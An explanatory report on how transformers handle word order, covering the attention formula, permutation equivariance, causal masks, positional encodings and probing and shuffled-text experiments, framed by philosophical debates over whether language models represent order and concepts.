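# Word order and concepts in transformers: what self-attention provides and what probing studies show

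## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A transformer is an artificial neural network, a program that learns a task by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples in its training data. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the dominant architecture for language models. One deflationary account of these models holds that they pick up regularities in text without order and without concepts. This account conflates two claims made by different people, and each claim has a modest reading and a drastic one. Separating them requires a basic understanding of how a transformer works.

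### The parts of a transformer

Before 2017 the standard networks for text were recurrent. They processed a sentence one word at a time, so the order of the computation gave them the word order. This was slow, because the computation for each word had to wait for the result of the one before. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence, so a transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, but it needs another way to represent their order. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), it uses a position vector, and the drawback is that the computation needed to compare all pairs of positions grows with the square of the passage's length.

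A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words such as *-ing*. The English–German system of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of numbers (512 in that system) whose values are learned in training. This initial embedding does not depend on context, so the token *bank* gets the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

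The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the encoder of the original system and 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Each layer has two parts. The first is self-attention. For each token, it computes a weighted mix of vectors from the tokens available to that token, with more weight on those that matter in context. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where a useful mix for *it* would draw on *class*. Each layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned weights. The second part is a small feed-forward network that applies the same transformation to each token's vector separately. One token's vector can therefore affect another's only through attention.

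Each part adds its output to a running sum at the token's position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at any point is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector at a given position and layer is called an activation, and researchers looking for order or concepts inside a model mostly study activations. After the last layer, a final step turns the activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

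Developers train an autoregressive model, such as those in the GPT series, to predict the next token from the earlier ones. They train a masked model, such as Google's BERT, to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In both cases, training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually appeared in the text more probable. Developers don't supply definitions of grammatical categories such as "noun" or concepts such as "dog". They train chatbots further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

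### Regularities and the distributional hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues worked out what a transformer can learn from predicting the next token in the simplest case, a model with no layers, just the embedding and the final step. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is match how often each token follows each other token in the training text. After *Barack*, for example, it would probably predict *Obama*. A single layer of attention adds patterns with a gap in them, in which an earlier token and the current one jointly change the odds of the next. These are regularities, but few people would call them concepts.

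The distributional hypothesis, which holds that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, is decades older than the transformer. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) compared *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. He argued that as a collection of English sentences grows, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* turn up in almost the same contexts, apart from unusual sentences like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". *Lawyer* shares only some of those contexts. For example, people seldom say that a lawyer has examined their eyes. Harris considered how often such sentences occur, regardless of whether they might be true, and concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution."

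Training on text produces something similar without a linguist. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training tunes the vectors to predict surrounding words, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together.

The hypothesis is also associated with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Textbooks tend to cite Harris and Firth together. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, went back to the original texts and found that the two theories differ considerably. Harris described only which linguistic forms occur with which others. Firth started from what he called the context of situation, which included the participants, what they were doing and the objects around them. A model trained only on text gets plenty of Harris's kind of context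 but only written traces of Firth's.

The original texts also fit poorly with the phrase "regularities without order". Harris defined a word's environment as the other elements that occur with it, "each in a particular position", so his notion of distribution includes order. He also wrote that language is "not merely a bag of words". Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, did separate the habitual company of a word from grammatical order, but only because he handled grammar at another level of analysis. Neither man thought that distribution accounts for all of meaning. Firth warned against treating a word's company as its whole conceptual meaning, and Harris denied that the structure of language matches a structure of meanings one-to-one. The correlation Harris described supports judgements of similarity, but a learner who knows that *oculist* is closer to *eye-doctor*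 than to *lawyer* may still not know what any of the three is.

### Two claims, each with two readings

On its weak reading, the claim about order is that the design of self-attention includes no record of which token came first. Vaswani and colleagues noted that their model had no recurrence and no convolution (an operation that slides over neighbouring words), so they had to "inject some information" about position for it to use order. They did this by adding a positional encoding to each embedding.

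The strong reading is that a trained model never represents word order and treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, whatever positional information its designers add. The most famous related argument is one Noam Chomsky made in 1957 against the statistical models of his day. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky held that a model based on frequency would score both as equally remote from English. A model blind to order would also have to score them alike, because the second string is the first one backwards. But Chomsky doubted that statistics could yield grammar, of which word order is only a part, so his argument does not directly support the narrower claim that a transformer cannot distinguish one word order from another.

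The claim about concepts divides in the same way. The weak reading is that designers don't build concepts into the model. A classical symbolic program manipulates discrete symbols by explicit rules, and its programmers decide what the symbols stand for. A transformer has no slot marked DOG. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised the general worry about neural networks in 1988. They argued that the networks either fail to capture the way thoughts are built from reusable parts or succeed by implementing a classical symbolic system.

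The strong reading is that a trained model never comes to represent concepts either. The sceptics whom Millière and Buckner discuss come close to this without stating it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models cannot learn meaning because their training data lacks the link between language and the world. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus argued in 2024 that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. Bender and Koller's argument is chiefly about what words connect to, and Titus's is about what drives the output, so one could accept either and still not know what structure the activations contain.

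It is an easy mistake to infer the strong readings from the weak ones, which are true or nearly true. The weak readings describe the model before training, while the strong ones describe it after training, when it has weights (over a hundred billion in the larger systems) that no designer chose. Millière and Buckner describe a similar error, which they call the redescription fallacy. It is the argument that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot do anything sophisticated. They find two faults in this argument. Models in practical use have had further training for other purposes, and the objective used to train a system does not completely describe what the system does.

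Subject–verb agreement is an example. No one builds the English rule into a transformer. Yet in the standard test, modern models generally give *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner also report an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) whose result is harder to explain by memorization. The training text contained only sentences with the subject and verb side by side, but the models still applied agreement correctly in new sentences where many words separated the two.

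A model's design does settle some questions. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute under given constraints, and no amount of training could teach a model word order if no information about order ever entered it. A sound argument can therefore go from a weak reading to a strong one, but it needs another premise. For order, the premise would be that no information about position enters the model, which is a mathematical question. The argument about concepts would need the premise that text lacks something concepts require. Bender and Koller defend a premise of that kind, and assessing it requires philosophy.

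A model's successes do not prove the reverse either. Thousands of game transcripts in the training data could explain plausible chess moves, and models can pass a benchmark by using surface cues that happen to correlate with the right answers.

### What counts as a concept

Much of the disagreement about concepts in language models is about what the word "concept" means. In this report, a concept is a stable representation of a kind of thing, property or relation that a system can reuse and combine across contexts. The statistic that links *Barack* to *Obama* is not a concept by this definition, because it describes one token following another and does not represent a kind of thing. An activation pattern that occurred with dogs in one sentence and with something else in the next would not be a concept either, because it would not be stable.

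The requirement for combination comes from the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn started. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Philosophers call this systematicity, and the usual explanation is that the thinker has the parts and a way of combining them. The two sentences contain the same words, so a system that did not represent order, or some substitute for it such as case endings, could not tell them apart. The two halves of the claim are therefore less independent than they look.

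The definition allows for degrees of combination. On the artificial test languages that Millière and Buckner review, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. In early tests, they almost always failed to build structures unlike any in training, such as deeper nestings of prepositional phrases. Later work traced some of that failure to quirks of the test format, and the models improved markedly once researchers removed them. This performance falls short of the guaranteed rule-following of a symbolic program, but people are not perfectly systematic either, and it would be odd to deny that they have concepts because of it.

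The definition also omits a link to the world, which many philosophers would include. One reason to leave it out comes from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argued in 2022 that *justice* and *perpetual motion machine* are meaningful though neither has a clear referent, and that such terms get their meaning from their place in a web of related concepts, which text reflects. Millière and Buckner doubt that this settles much, because statistical correlations might amount to such a web or might only simulate one. Anyone who thinks that a concept must be about something will find the definition incomplete, but it lets us ask whether a model has reusable internal structure without first settling the dispute over reference.

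### Present, used, referring

Suppose a model has just processed the subject of a sentence, and we want to know whether it represents that subject as singular or plural.

Researchers usually test whether information about a property is present in the activations by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from them. The presence of information is a weak requirement, because every effect carries information about its cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the old example of smoke, which carries information about fire, whether or not anyone notices, because fire causes it.

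To test whether the model also uses the information, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model got worse at subject–verb agreement. If the verbs had stayed the same, the information would have been present but unused.

The last question is whether the internal state refers to anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the required connection referential grounding, and they distinguish it from four other things called grounding. A word may be tied to sensory images, to other words (as Harris's *oculist* is), to an interpretation that two speakers have agreed on, or to entries in a database. These ties all connect one representation with another, and only referential grounding connects a representation with the thing itself without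 an outside interpreter.

Anything that can refer can also misrepresent. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges can misrepresent, because they also respond to certain drawings in which people see an edge that is not there. Smoke is a sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it. Most philosophers in this tradition explain the difference by saying that evolution or learning gave the cells the function of detecting edges, which they perform badly when they respond to such a drawing.

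Millière and Buckner sketch a way to test whether a language model has made an error of this sort. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe classifies the activation as plural, researchers can shift the activation towards singular, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the model now writes a singular verb. If it does, that is some evidence that the model had represented the subject as plural, rather than representing it correctly and failing to use that information.

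Grammatical number is a property of text, though, so a model could pass all of these tests without referring to anything outside language. Word order is also a property of text, so presence and use are enough to judge the claim that transformers learn without order. The claim about concepts requires further evidence if a concept must also be about something in the world.

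## How self-attention weighs tokens and where word order comes from

A transformer without positional encoding gets no information about position if every token can attend to every other. GPT-style models get some information about position even without positional encoding, because their causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

Despite its name, a masked model such as BERT does not use the causal mask found in autoregressive models such as GPT, so its tokens attend in both directions.

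### The attention formula

An attention head first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights. The results are the token's query, its key and its value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first, and the value is what the second token contributes to the mix. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, sets out the steps. For each token, the head does the following:

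1. It takes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key. That is, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.
2. It divides each of these scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and very large scores would leave training with almost no gradient to follow.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1.
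4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole operation fits on one line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The matrix QKᵀ has a row and a column for every token, and softmax works on each row separately.

In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) explains why self-attention needs weights. A token's value vector depends on that token alone, so without attention weights a layer would process the words of a sentence as unrelated samples.

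Each head in a layer has its own query, key and value matrices, so one head can put most of its weight on the previous token while another picks out tokens by their content. The layer then joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*).

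A toy example shows the formula at work. Give *dog* the vector (1, 0), *bites* (0, 1) and *man* (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let all three weight matrices be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and skip the division by √d. Each word's query, key and value are then simply its own vector. In "dog bites man", the scores for *bites* are:

- with *dog*: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0
- with *bites*: 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
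- with *man*: 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1

Raising e to these powers gives 1, 2.718 and 2.718, and dividing each result by their total gives weights of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. The new vector for *bites* is 0.155 × (1, 0) + 0.422 × (0, 1) + 0.422 × (1, 1), or about (0.58, 0.84).

In "man bites dog", the same three dot products appear in a different order. The weights and the weighted sum are unchanged, so *bites* again gets (0.58, 0.84). This vector includes information from both of the other words but doesn't indicate which of them does the biting.

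### Why reordering the input only reorders the output

The same result holds for any choice of numbers. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes attention as a weighted average over a set of tokens, and an average does not depend on the order in which its terms are added. To prove this in general, let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of any matrix it multiplies.

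1. The weight matrices act on each row separately, so the reordered input PX has queries PQ, keys PK and values PV.
2. The scores become (PQ)(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ. These are the old scores with the rows and columns reordered.
3. Softmax treats each row separately and does not depend on the order of the entries in it, so the weights become PAPᵀ, where A is the old matrix of weights.
4. The output is PAPᵀPV. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAV, the old output with its rows reordered.

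This property is called permutation equivariance. The other parts of a layer process each token's vector separately, so they have the property too, as does a stack of any number of layers. Such a model would produce the same five vectors for Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and for its reversal, but in the opposite order.

The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot change the result. For a bare transformer without a causal mask, the strong claim about order therefore follows from the weak one.

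### What the causal mask changes

To apply a causal mask, the model sets every score between a token and a later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, later tokens get no weight. In the formula, this amounts to adding a matrix M, which has zeros where attention is allowed and minus infinity elsewhere:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

The proof now fails at its second step. When the tokens move, QKᵀ moves with them but M stays where it is.

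In the example, *bites* can now draw only on itself and the word before it. In "dog bites man", the scores are 0 for *dog* and 1 for *bites*, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is (0.27, 0.73). In "man bites dog", the scores are 1 and 1, the weights are equal, and the output is (0.5, 1.0). One layer of masked attention has given the verb a different vector in each sentence without a positional encoding.

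The causal mask adds only coarse information about word order. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) splits the attention weights into a factor for content and a factor for position. It proves that, with only a causal mask, the positional factor for the token in place i is 1/i for each of the i tokens it can attend to and 0 for later tokens. The previous token therefore gets the same positional factor as one fifty tokens back.

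We can see this limit by adding a full stop with the vector (0, 0) to the end of both sentences. The full stop can attend to everything before it. Its scores are all 0, so it gives each of the four tokens a weight of 0.25, and its output is (0.5, 0.5) in both sentences. A model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so a one-layer model would make the same prediction after "dog bites man." as after "man bites dog."

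A second layer removes the tie. It works on the outputs of the first layer, which already differ because each word had different words before it. The table shows the vectors after the second layer repeats the same operation. For simplicity, it leaves out the feed-forward networks and the residual stream.

| Vector | "dog bites man." | "man bites dog." |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* after one layer | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.84, 0.58) |
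| *bites* after one layer | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| *man* after one layer | (0.79, 0.79) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| full stop after one layer | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| full stop after two layers | (0.65, 0.53) | (0.74, 0.80) |

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, generalizes this explanation. Each layer on its own processes its input as a set, but a stack of layers with a causal mask can process a sequence. Irie calls a model fully position-sensitive if changing the input at one position changes the output at that position and every later one. Models with several causally masked layers have this property, but one-layer models do not. A model can lack permutation equivariance and still not be fully position-sensitive. In the one-layer model above, the vector for *bites* changed, but the model still cannot tell the two finished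 sentences apart.

### A theorem that seems to rule this out

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) appears to contradict all this. It states a "necessity" theorem that a transformer with no positional signal is permutation equivariant and therefore cannot solve any task that depends on word order. The paper concludes that the question of whether transformers need positional encodings is closed.

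The theorem, whose proof is essentially the one given above, does not cover autoregressive models. The softmax runs over the full row of scores, no causal mask appears in the definitions or the proof, and the language-model experiments use BERT, which has no causal mask. Two layers of causally masked attention without positional encodings are a counterexample to extending the theorem to autoregressive models, as the full-stop example shows.

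If the causal mask counts as a positional signal, the theorem as worded is also true of GPT-style models, but it no longer shows that they need positional encodings.

### Encodings that designers add

Most transformers use positional encodings. The simplest method gives each position its own vector and adds it to the embedding of the token there. This breaks permutation equivariance because the position vectors stay in place when the tokens are reordered.

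Vaswani and colleagues computed these vectors from sine and cosine waves. The numbers in the vector for position i come in pairs:

sin(ωi) and cos(ωi), where ω = 10000^(−2k/d) for pair number k = 0, 1, 2 and so on

Here d is the length of the embedding. Each pair acts like a clock hand that turns by a fixed angle from one token to the next. The first pair completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest takes roughly 60,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones distinguish the beginning of a long passage from its end.

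Alternatively, the position vectors can be learned. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them like any other weight. BERT and GPT-3 both use this method. Its drawback is that a model trained on passages of 1,024 tokens has no vector for position 1,025. The learned vectors acquire some structure. In a pretrained BERT, Cirrincione found that nearer positions had more similar vectors in about three quarters of comparisons, against half for random vectors.

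Adding position to content affects the scores in a way that one can write out. If e is a token's embedding and p its position vector, the score between tokens i and j is

(eᵢ + pᵢ) M (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

where M now stands for the product of the query and key matrices, leaving out the scaling. Multiplied out, this has one term for the two contents, one for the two positions and two that mix content with position. A head can learn to rely on any of them. However, the vector for *bites* in third place is not the vector for *bites* in thirtieth place, even when its neighbours are the same.

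Relative encodings avoid this by putting distance directly into the attention scores. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

The method that modern language models have mostly settled on is the rotary encoding, or RoPE. It leaves the embeddings alone. Inside each head, it splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gelberg and colleagues give the formula. If R is the rotation for one step and Rⁱ is that rotation repeated i times, the score between the query in place i and the key in place j is

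(Rⁱqᵢ)ᵀ(Rʲkⱼ)/√d = qᵢᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ kⱼ/√d

The two sides are equal because turning both vectors by the same angle does not change their dot product. The dot product depends only on the difference between the angles, which depends on j − i. As in the sinusoidal encoding, some coordinate pairs turn quickly and others slowly.

We can add this to the toy example, with a rotation of one radian (about 57 degrees) per position and no causal mask. The score between *bites* and *man* is now 1.38 when *man* comes directly after *bites* and −0.30 when it comes directly before. The output for *bites* is (0.62, 0.94) in "dog bites man" and (0.53, 0.60) in "man bites dog". Putting *yesterday* in front of either sentence raises every position number by one but doesn't change these scores.

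Rotary encodings affect the attention weights but don't rotate the values. Tsai and colleagues found in 2019, using older encodings, that models did better when position affected the comparison of tokens but not the values.

In trained models, position and content seem to contribute to attention scores largely independently, although the formula allows them to interact in complicated ways. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, took scores from a Llama model, held the query fixed and varied the key and the distance independently. The sum of one number for the distance and one for the key had a correlation of about 0.95 with the real scores. Randomly initialised weights do not show the pattern that produces this fit, so the model must have learned it.

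Han and Ji use this to explain why such models tolerate small disturbances in word order. If position is an added term in the score, a slightly wrong distance changes the weights a little but does not change how well the tokens' contents match. When Han and Ji shuffled 5% of the tokens over short distances, accuracy on a question-answering test fell only from 42.5% to 42.3%. With half the tokens shuffled, it fell to 37.4%. The model therefore still uses word order, since shuffling would not affect a model that ignored it.

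### Models trained without positional encodings

Mathematically, a deep autoregressive model could learn word order from its causal mask alone, but this doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so in training. Irie and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers with and without positional encodings. On a corpus of books, the models without them did slightly better. The result attracted little attention, and other researchers later rediscovered it.

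The best-known rediscovery is by Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained models that differed only in their positional encodings, on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and on part of the Pile, a larger collection of English text. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions.

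| Encoding | WikiText-103, 247M parameters | The Pile, 125M parameters | The Pile, 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 |

The models without encodings always came last, but not by much. On Wikipedia, the gap of 0.55 between no encoding and a learned one was smaller than the difference earlier researchers had seen between training runs of the same model. On the Pile, ALiBi's lead shrank from 2.2 to 0.6 as the models grew. In a concurrent study by other researchers, average accuracy on 27 practical tasks was 41.2% without encodings, 41.7% with learned ones and 43.7% with ALiBi.

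Low perplexity alone doesn't prove that a model represents the order of its input, so Haviv and colleagues trained a probe, in this case a small neural network, to predict a token's position (from 0 to 1,023) from its activation in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. By the fourth, it was fairly accurate, and in the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned encodings. It was more precise near the start of a passage than later in it.

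They also tested whether order affected the predictions. They chose a random token, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured how badly the model predicted it. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. A model that treated the earlier text as an unordered collection would have had the same loss after the shuffle. The experiment therefore refutes the strong claim about order for this model, which had no positional encoding. It doesn't show that the model relies on the absolute positions that the probe picked up, since the model could be using relative order instead.

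Haviv and colleagues attributed the result to the causal mask. Consistent with this, a masked language model they trained without positional encodings failed to learn properly.

### How position gets into the activations

That paper's conjecture was that the model can in effect count the tokens before each one. For example, suppose every passage begins with a special start marker and one head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. The marker then contributes a fifth of the mix at the fifth token and a hundredth at the hundredth. The feed-forward network that follows can convert this fraction into a position. Gelberg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that the first layer can reconstruct positions exactly and that later layers can then imitate either absolute or relative encodings.

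This also fits with the failure of the one-layer model. The first layer can add a token's position to its vector, but the second layer is the earliest where a token can draw on other tokens whose vectors already reflect their positions.

However, Gelberg and colleagues prove that if every token in the input is the same, a model with a causal mask and no positional encodings gives the same output at every position. This is because attention averages the tokens' vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many are included.

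In ordinary text, which is more varied, the averaging leaves other traces of position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that tokens close to each other end up with similar vectors because they average over almost the same predecessors. For example, the eleventh token averages the same ten vectors as the tenth, plus one more.

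In an idealised case, all the original vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, and attention weights all visible tokens equally. The cosine similarity between the outputs at positions m and n, with m the smaller, is then √(m/n), where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20. For positions 1,000 and 1,001 it is 0.9995, so neighbours become harder to separate later in a passage. This may partly explain why the probe of Haviv and colleagues was less precise there.

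To test this, Zuo and colleagues trained small six-layer models without position encodings on tasks that depend on order, such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. For each token, they compared pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. The rate was close to the 50% expected by chance for the initial embeddings, and rose to between 80% and 95% after one layer in the trained models. In untrained models with random weights, it was 97% or more. The pattern therefore comes from the causal mask and doesn't need to be learned, although it disappears if the random starting weights are unusually large.

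In 2023, Chi and colleagues had offered an explanation based on the same averaging, but using the spread of the numbers in each vector. An average over more tokens tends to have a smaller spread, so the spread should fall steadily along the passage. Zuo and colleagues found this pattern in untrained models, but training disturbed it and reversed it in one model's last layer. Similarity between neighbours survived training better. Neither finding proves that the model uses this trace, because nobody in this experiment altered the similarities to see whether the answers changed.

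Researchers still disagree about how well a causal mask substitutes for a positional encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports an experiment in which the training data favoured particular positions. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour either end of the sequence, with or without a causal mask. Models with a causal mask and no encoding learned to favour only the beginning. If the mask worked by imitating a positional encoding, these models should have learned both preferences. This result is compatible with the proof that a model could reconstruct every position, because the proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

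### Dropping and mixing encodings in large models

Gelberg and colleagues argue that positional encodings speed up learning, even if the causal mask is enough in principle. At the start of training, the embeddings are small random vectors that differ little from one another. Without encodings, attention is then close to uniform, and Gelberg and colleagues prove that the gradients that would make a head prefer one position to another are small in every layer. With rotary encodings, a head can favour the current or previous token from the start. In their experiments, models without encodings had a higher loss throughout training.

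A model trained with rotary encodings on passages of a given length performs much worse on longer ones, because the greater distances between tokens produce rotations that did not occur in training. The usual remedy is to slow the rotations down so that they stay within the range used in training. Gelberg and colleagues found that one popular version, YaRN, kept perplexity low on long passages, but the model failed to retrieve facts from far back, much as if the text beyond the original length had been cut off. Their explanation is that heads that match tokens by content rely on the slowest rotations, which the remedy distorts most.

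They propose training a model with rotary encodings and then removing them. In one test, they trained a model for 14,000 steps with encodings and 2,000 without. It reached about the same loss as a model that kept its encodings for all 16,000 steps, and did better than one that never had any. Models trained this way could retrieve information from passages twice as long as those in training. They report similar results for existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. This suggests that an explicit encoding helps a model learn word order but isn't needed to retain it.

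Other developers mix the two designs in one model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes models that alternate between layers with rotary encodings and layers with none. The rotary layers give more weight to recent tokens and so handle local structure well, while the layers without encodings are better at retrieving information.

*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Kimi K3 and Jamba among the large models in current use that leave rotary encodings out of the layers in which tokens can attend to the whole preceding text. Its experiments, on models of 376 million to 3 billion parameters, compare several mixtures of attention with and without rotary encodings. Even within the length used in training, the mixtures had lower loss than a model with rotary encodings throughout. In most tests, the best ratio was three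 rotary heads to one head without an encoding. A larger share of heads without encodings made the models worse at handling longer text.

The parts of these models that do have encodings also provide information about order. In many of the models, most layers use a sliding window, which restricts each token to the most recent ones, such as the last 128. This stricter mask distinguishes near from far as well as earlier from later. Other models use linear attention, a variant that needs less computation because it replaces the list of earlier tokens with a running summary of fixed size. Its gates control how quickly older material fades from the summary. Liu and colleagues count this as a positional bias too, although it involves no position vectors or rotations.

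*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) argues that transformers with a sliding window and no positional encoding are Turing complete, meaning that with unlimited steps they can carry out any computation that a computer can. The construction needs only one layer with one head. At any one step, that layer cannot detect the order of the earlier tokens in its window, just as the one-layer model could not at the full stop. But the model writes its output one token at a time, and as the window moves along, the oldest tokens drop out first, which supplies information about order. The result concerns what some choice of weights could compute, not whether training on text would find those weights.

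## What happens when models are trained or tested on scrambled text

Masked language models trained on shuffled sentences do almost as well as normal ones on many standard language tests, mainly because those tests require little knowledge of word order. They fall further behind on tests that do require it. Models trained on normal text mostly fail to fill in a missing word when the surrounding words are shuffled.

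These findings come from different kinds of experiment, which are easy to confuse:

- Researchers can scramble the training text. The model keeps its positional encoding, so it still receives a position for every token, and it may learn normal word order later from other data.
- They can scramble the test input. The model has learned from normal text, and the experiment measures how much worse it does when the words arrive in the wrong order.
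- They can remove the positional encoding. A masked model then cannot distinguish one order from another, because its attention is permutation equivariant, even if all its text is in perfect order.

A model may do well in one of these experiments and badly in another.

### Training on shuffled sentences

Around 2020, a common explanation for the success of BERT and similar models was that they had learned English grammar during training. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested a simpler explanation, that most of the benefit comes from statistics about which words occur together. They trained RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter masked model much like BERT, on 16 gigabytes of English books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words of every sentence so that no word kept its place. In other versions, they kept runs of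 two, three or four words together and shuffled the runs.

For comparison, they trained two models on the normal text, one with position embeddings and one without. They trained a third on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes information about both word order and which words occur together.

All the models then went through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples of a single task, this time with the words in normal order. Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a collection of English tests. PAWS, a separate test, involves judging whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. A pair could be "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". The table gives accuracy in percent.

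| Training before fine-tuning | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Paraphrase (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 92.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| All words shuffled | 90.4 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 83.2 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Random words | 83.2 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| None (random weights) | 82.0 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Averaged over the tasks scored by accuracy, the fully shuffled model was only 3.3 points below the normal one. Keeping runs of four words together reduced the gap to 1.3 points. On CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 52 to 31 (100 would be perfect agreement with human judges). But the normal model's score on this task varied so much between runs that the comparison is unreliable.

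The bottom row shows that some of these tests are easy. A network with random weights, fine-tuned only on the task, classified the sentiment of 82% of sentences correctly. PAWS is harder. The model without position embeddings was trained only on normal text, but it did barely better on PAWS than the network with random weights because it could not distinguish the two flights.

The shuffled model had position embeddings, so it could have learned about word order during fine-tuning. To test this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well and tested the models on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks and noticeably on the others, and PAWS was among the tasks that depended most on normal order. The shuffled models had therefore learned some word order from the normal fine-tuning examples.

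### What probes found in the shuffled models

Sinha and colleagues also tested the models for grammar before fine-tuning. They trained probes to predict from the activations which word each word in a sentence depends on, as an adjective depends on its noun. On one standard collection of parsed sentences, a neural-network probe got 87.0% of these links right for the normal model and 79.4% for the one trained on fully shuffled sentences. The same kind of probe got 80.1% right for the model trained on random words, whose training text had no sentence structure. Most of the score must therefore come from something other than grammar learned in training.

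The models can also be tested without a probe, by hiding a verb and checking whether the model gives the correct form, singular or plural, a higher probability than the incorrect one. On sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, the normal model chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. On a second set of sentences, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. On a third set, the two models scored almost the same, but both did poorly and the results varied widely between runs.

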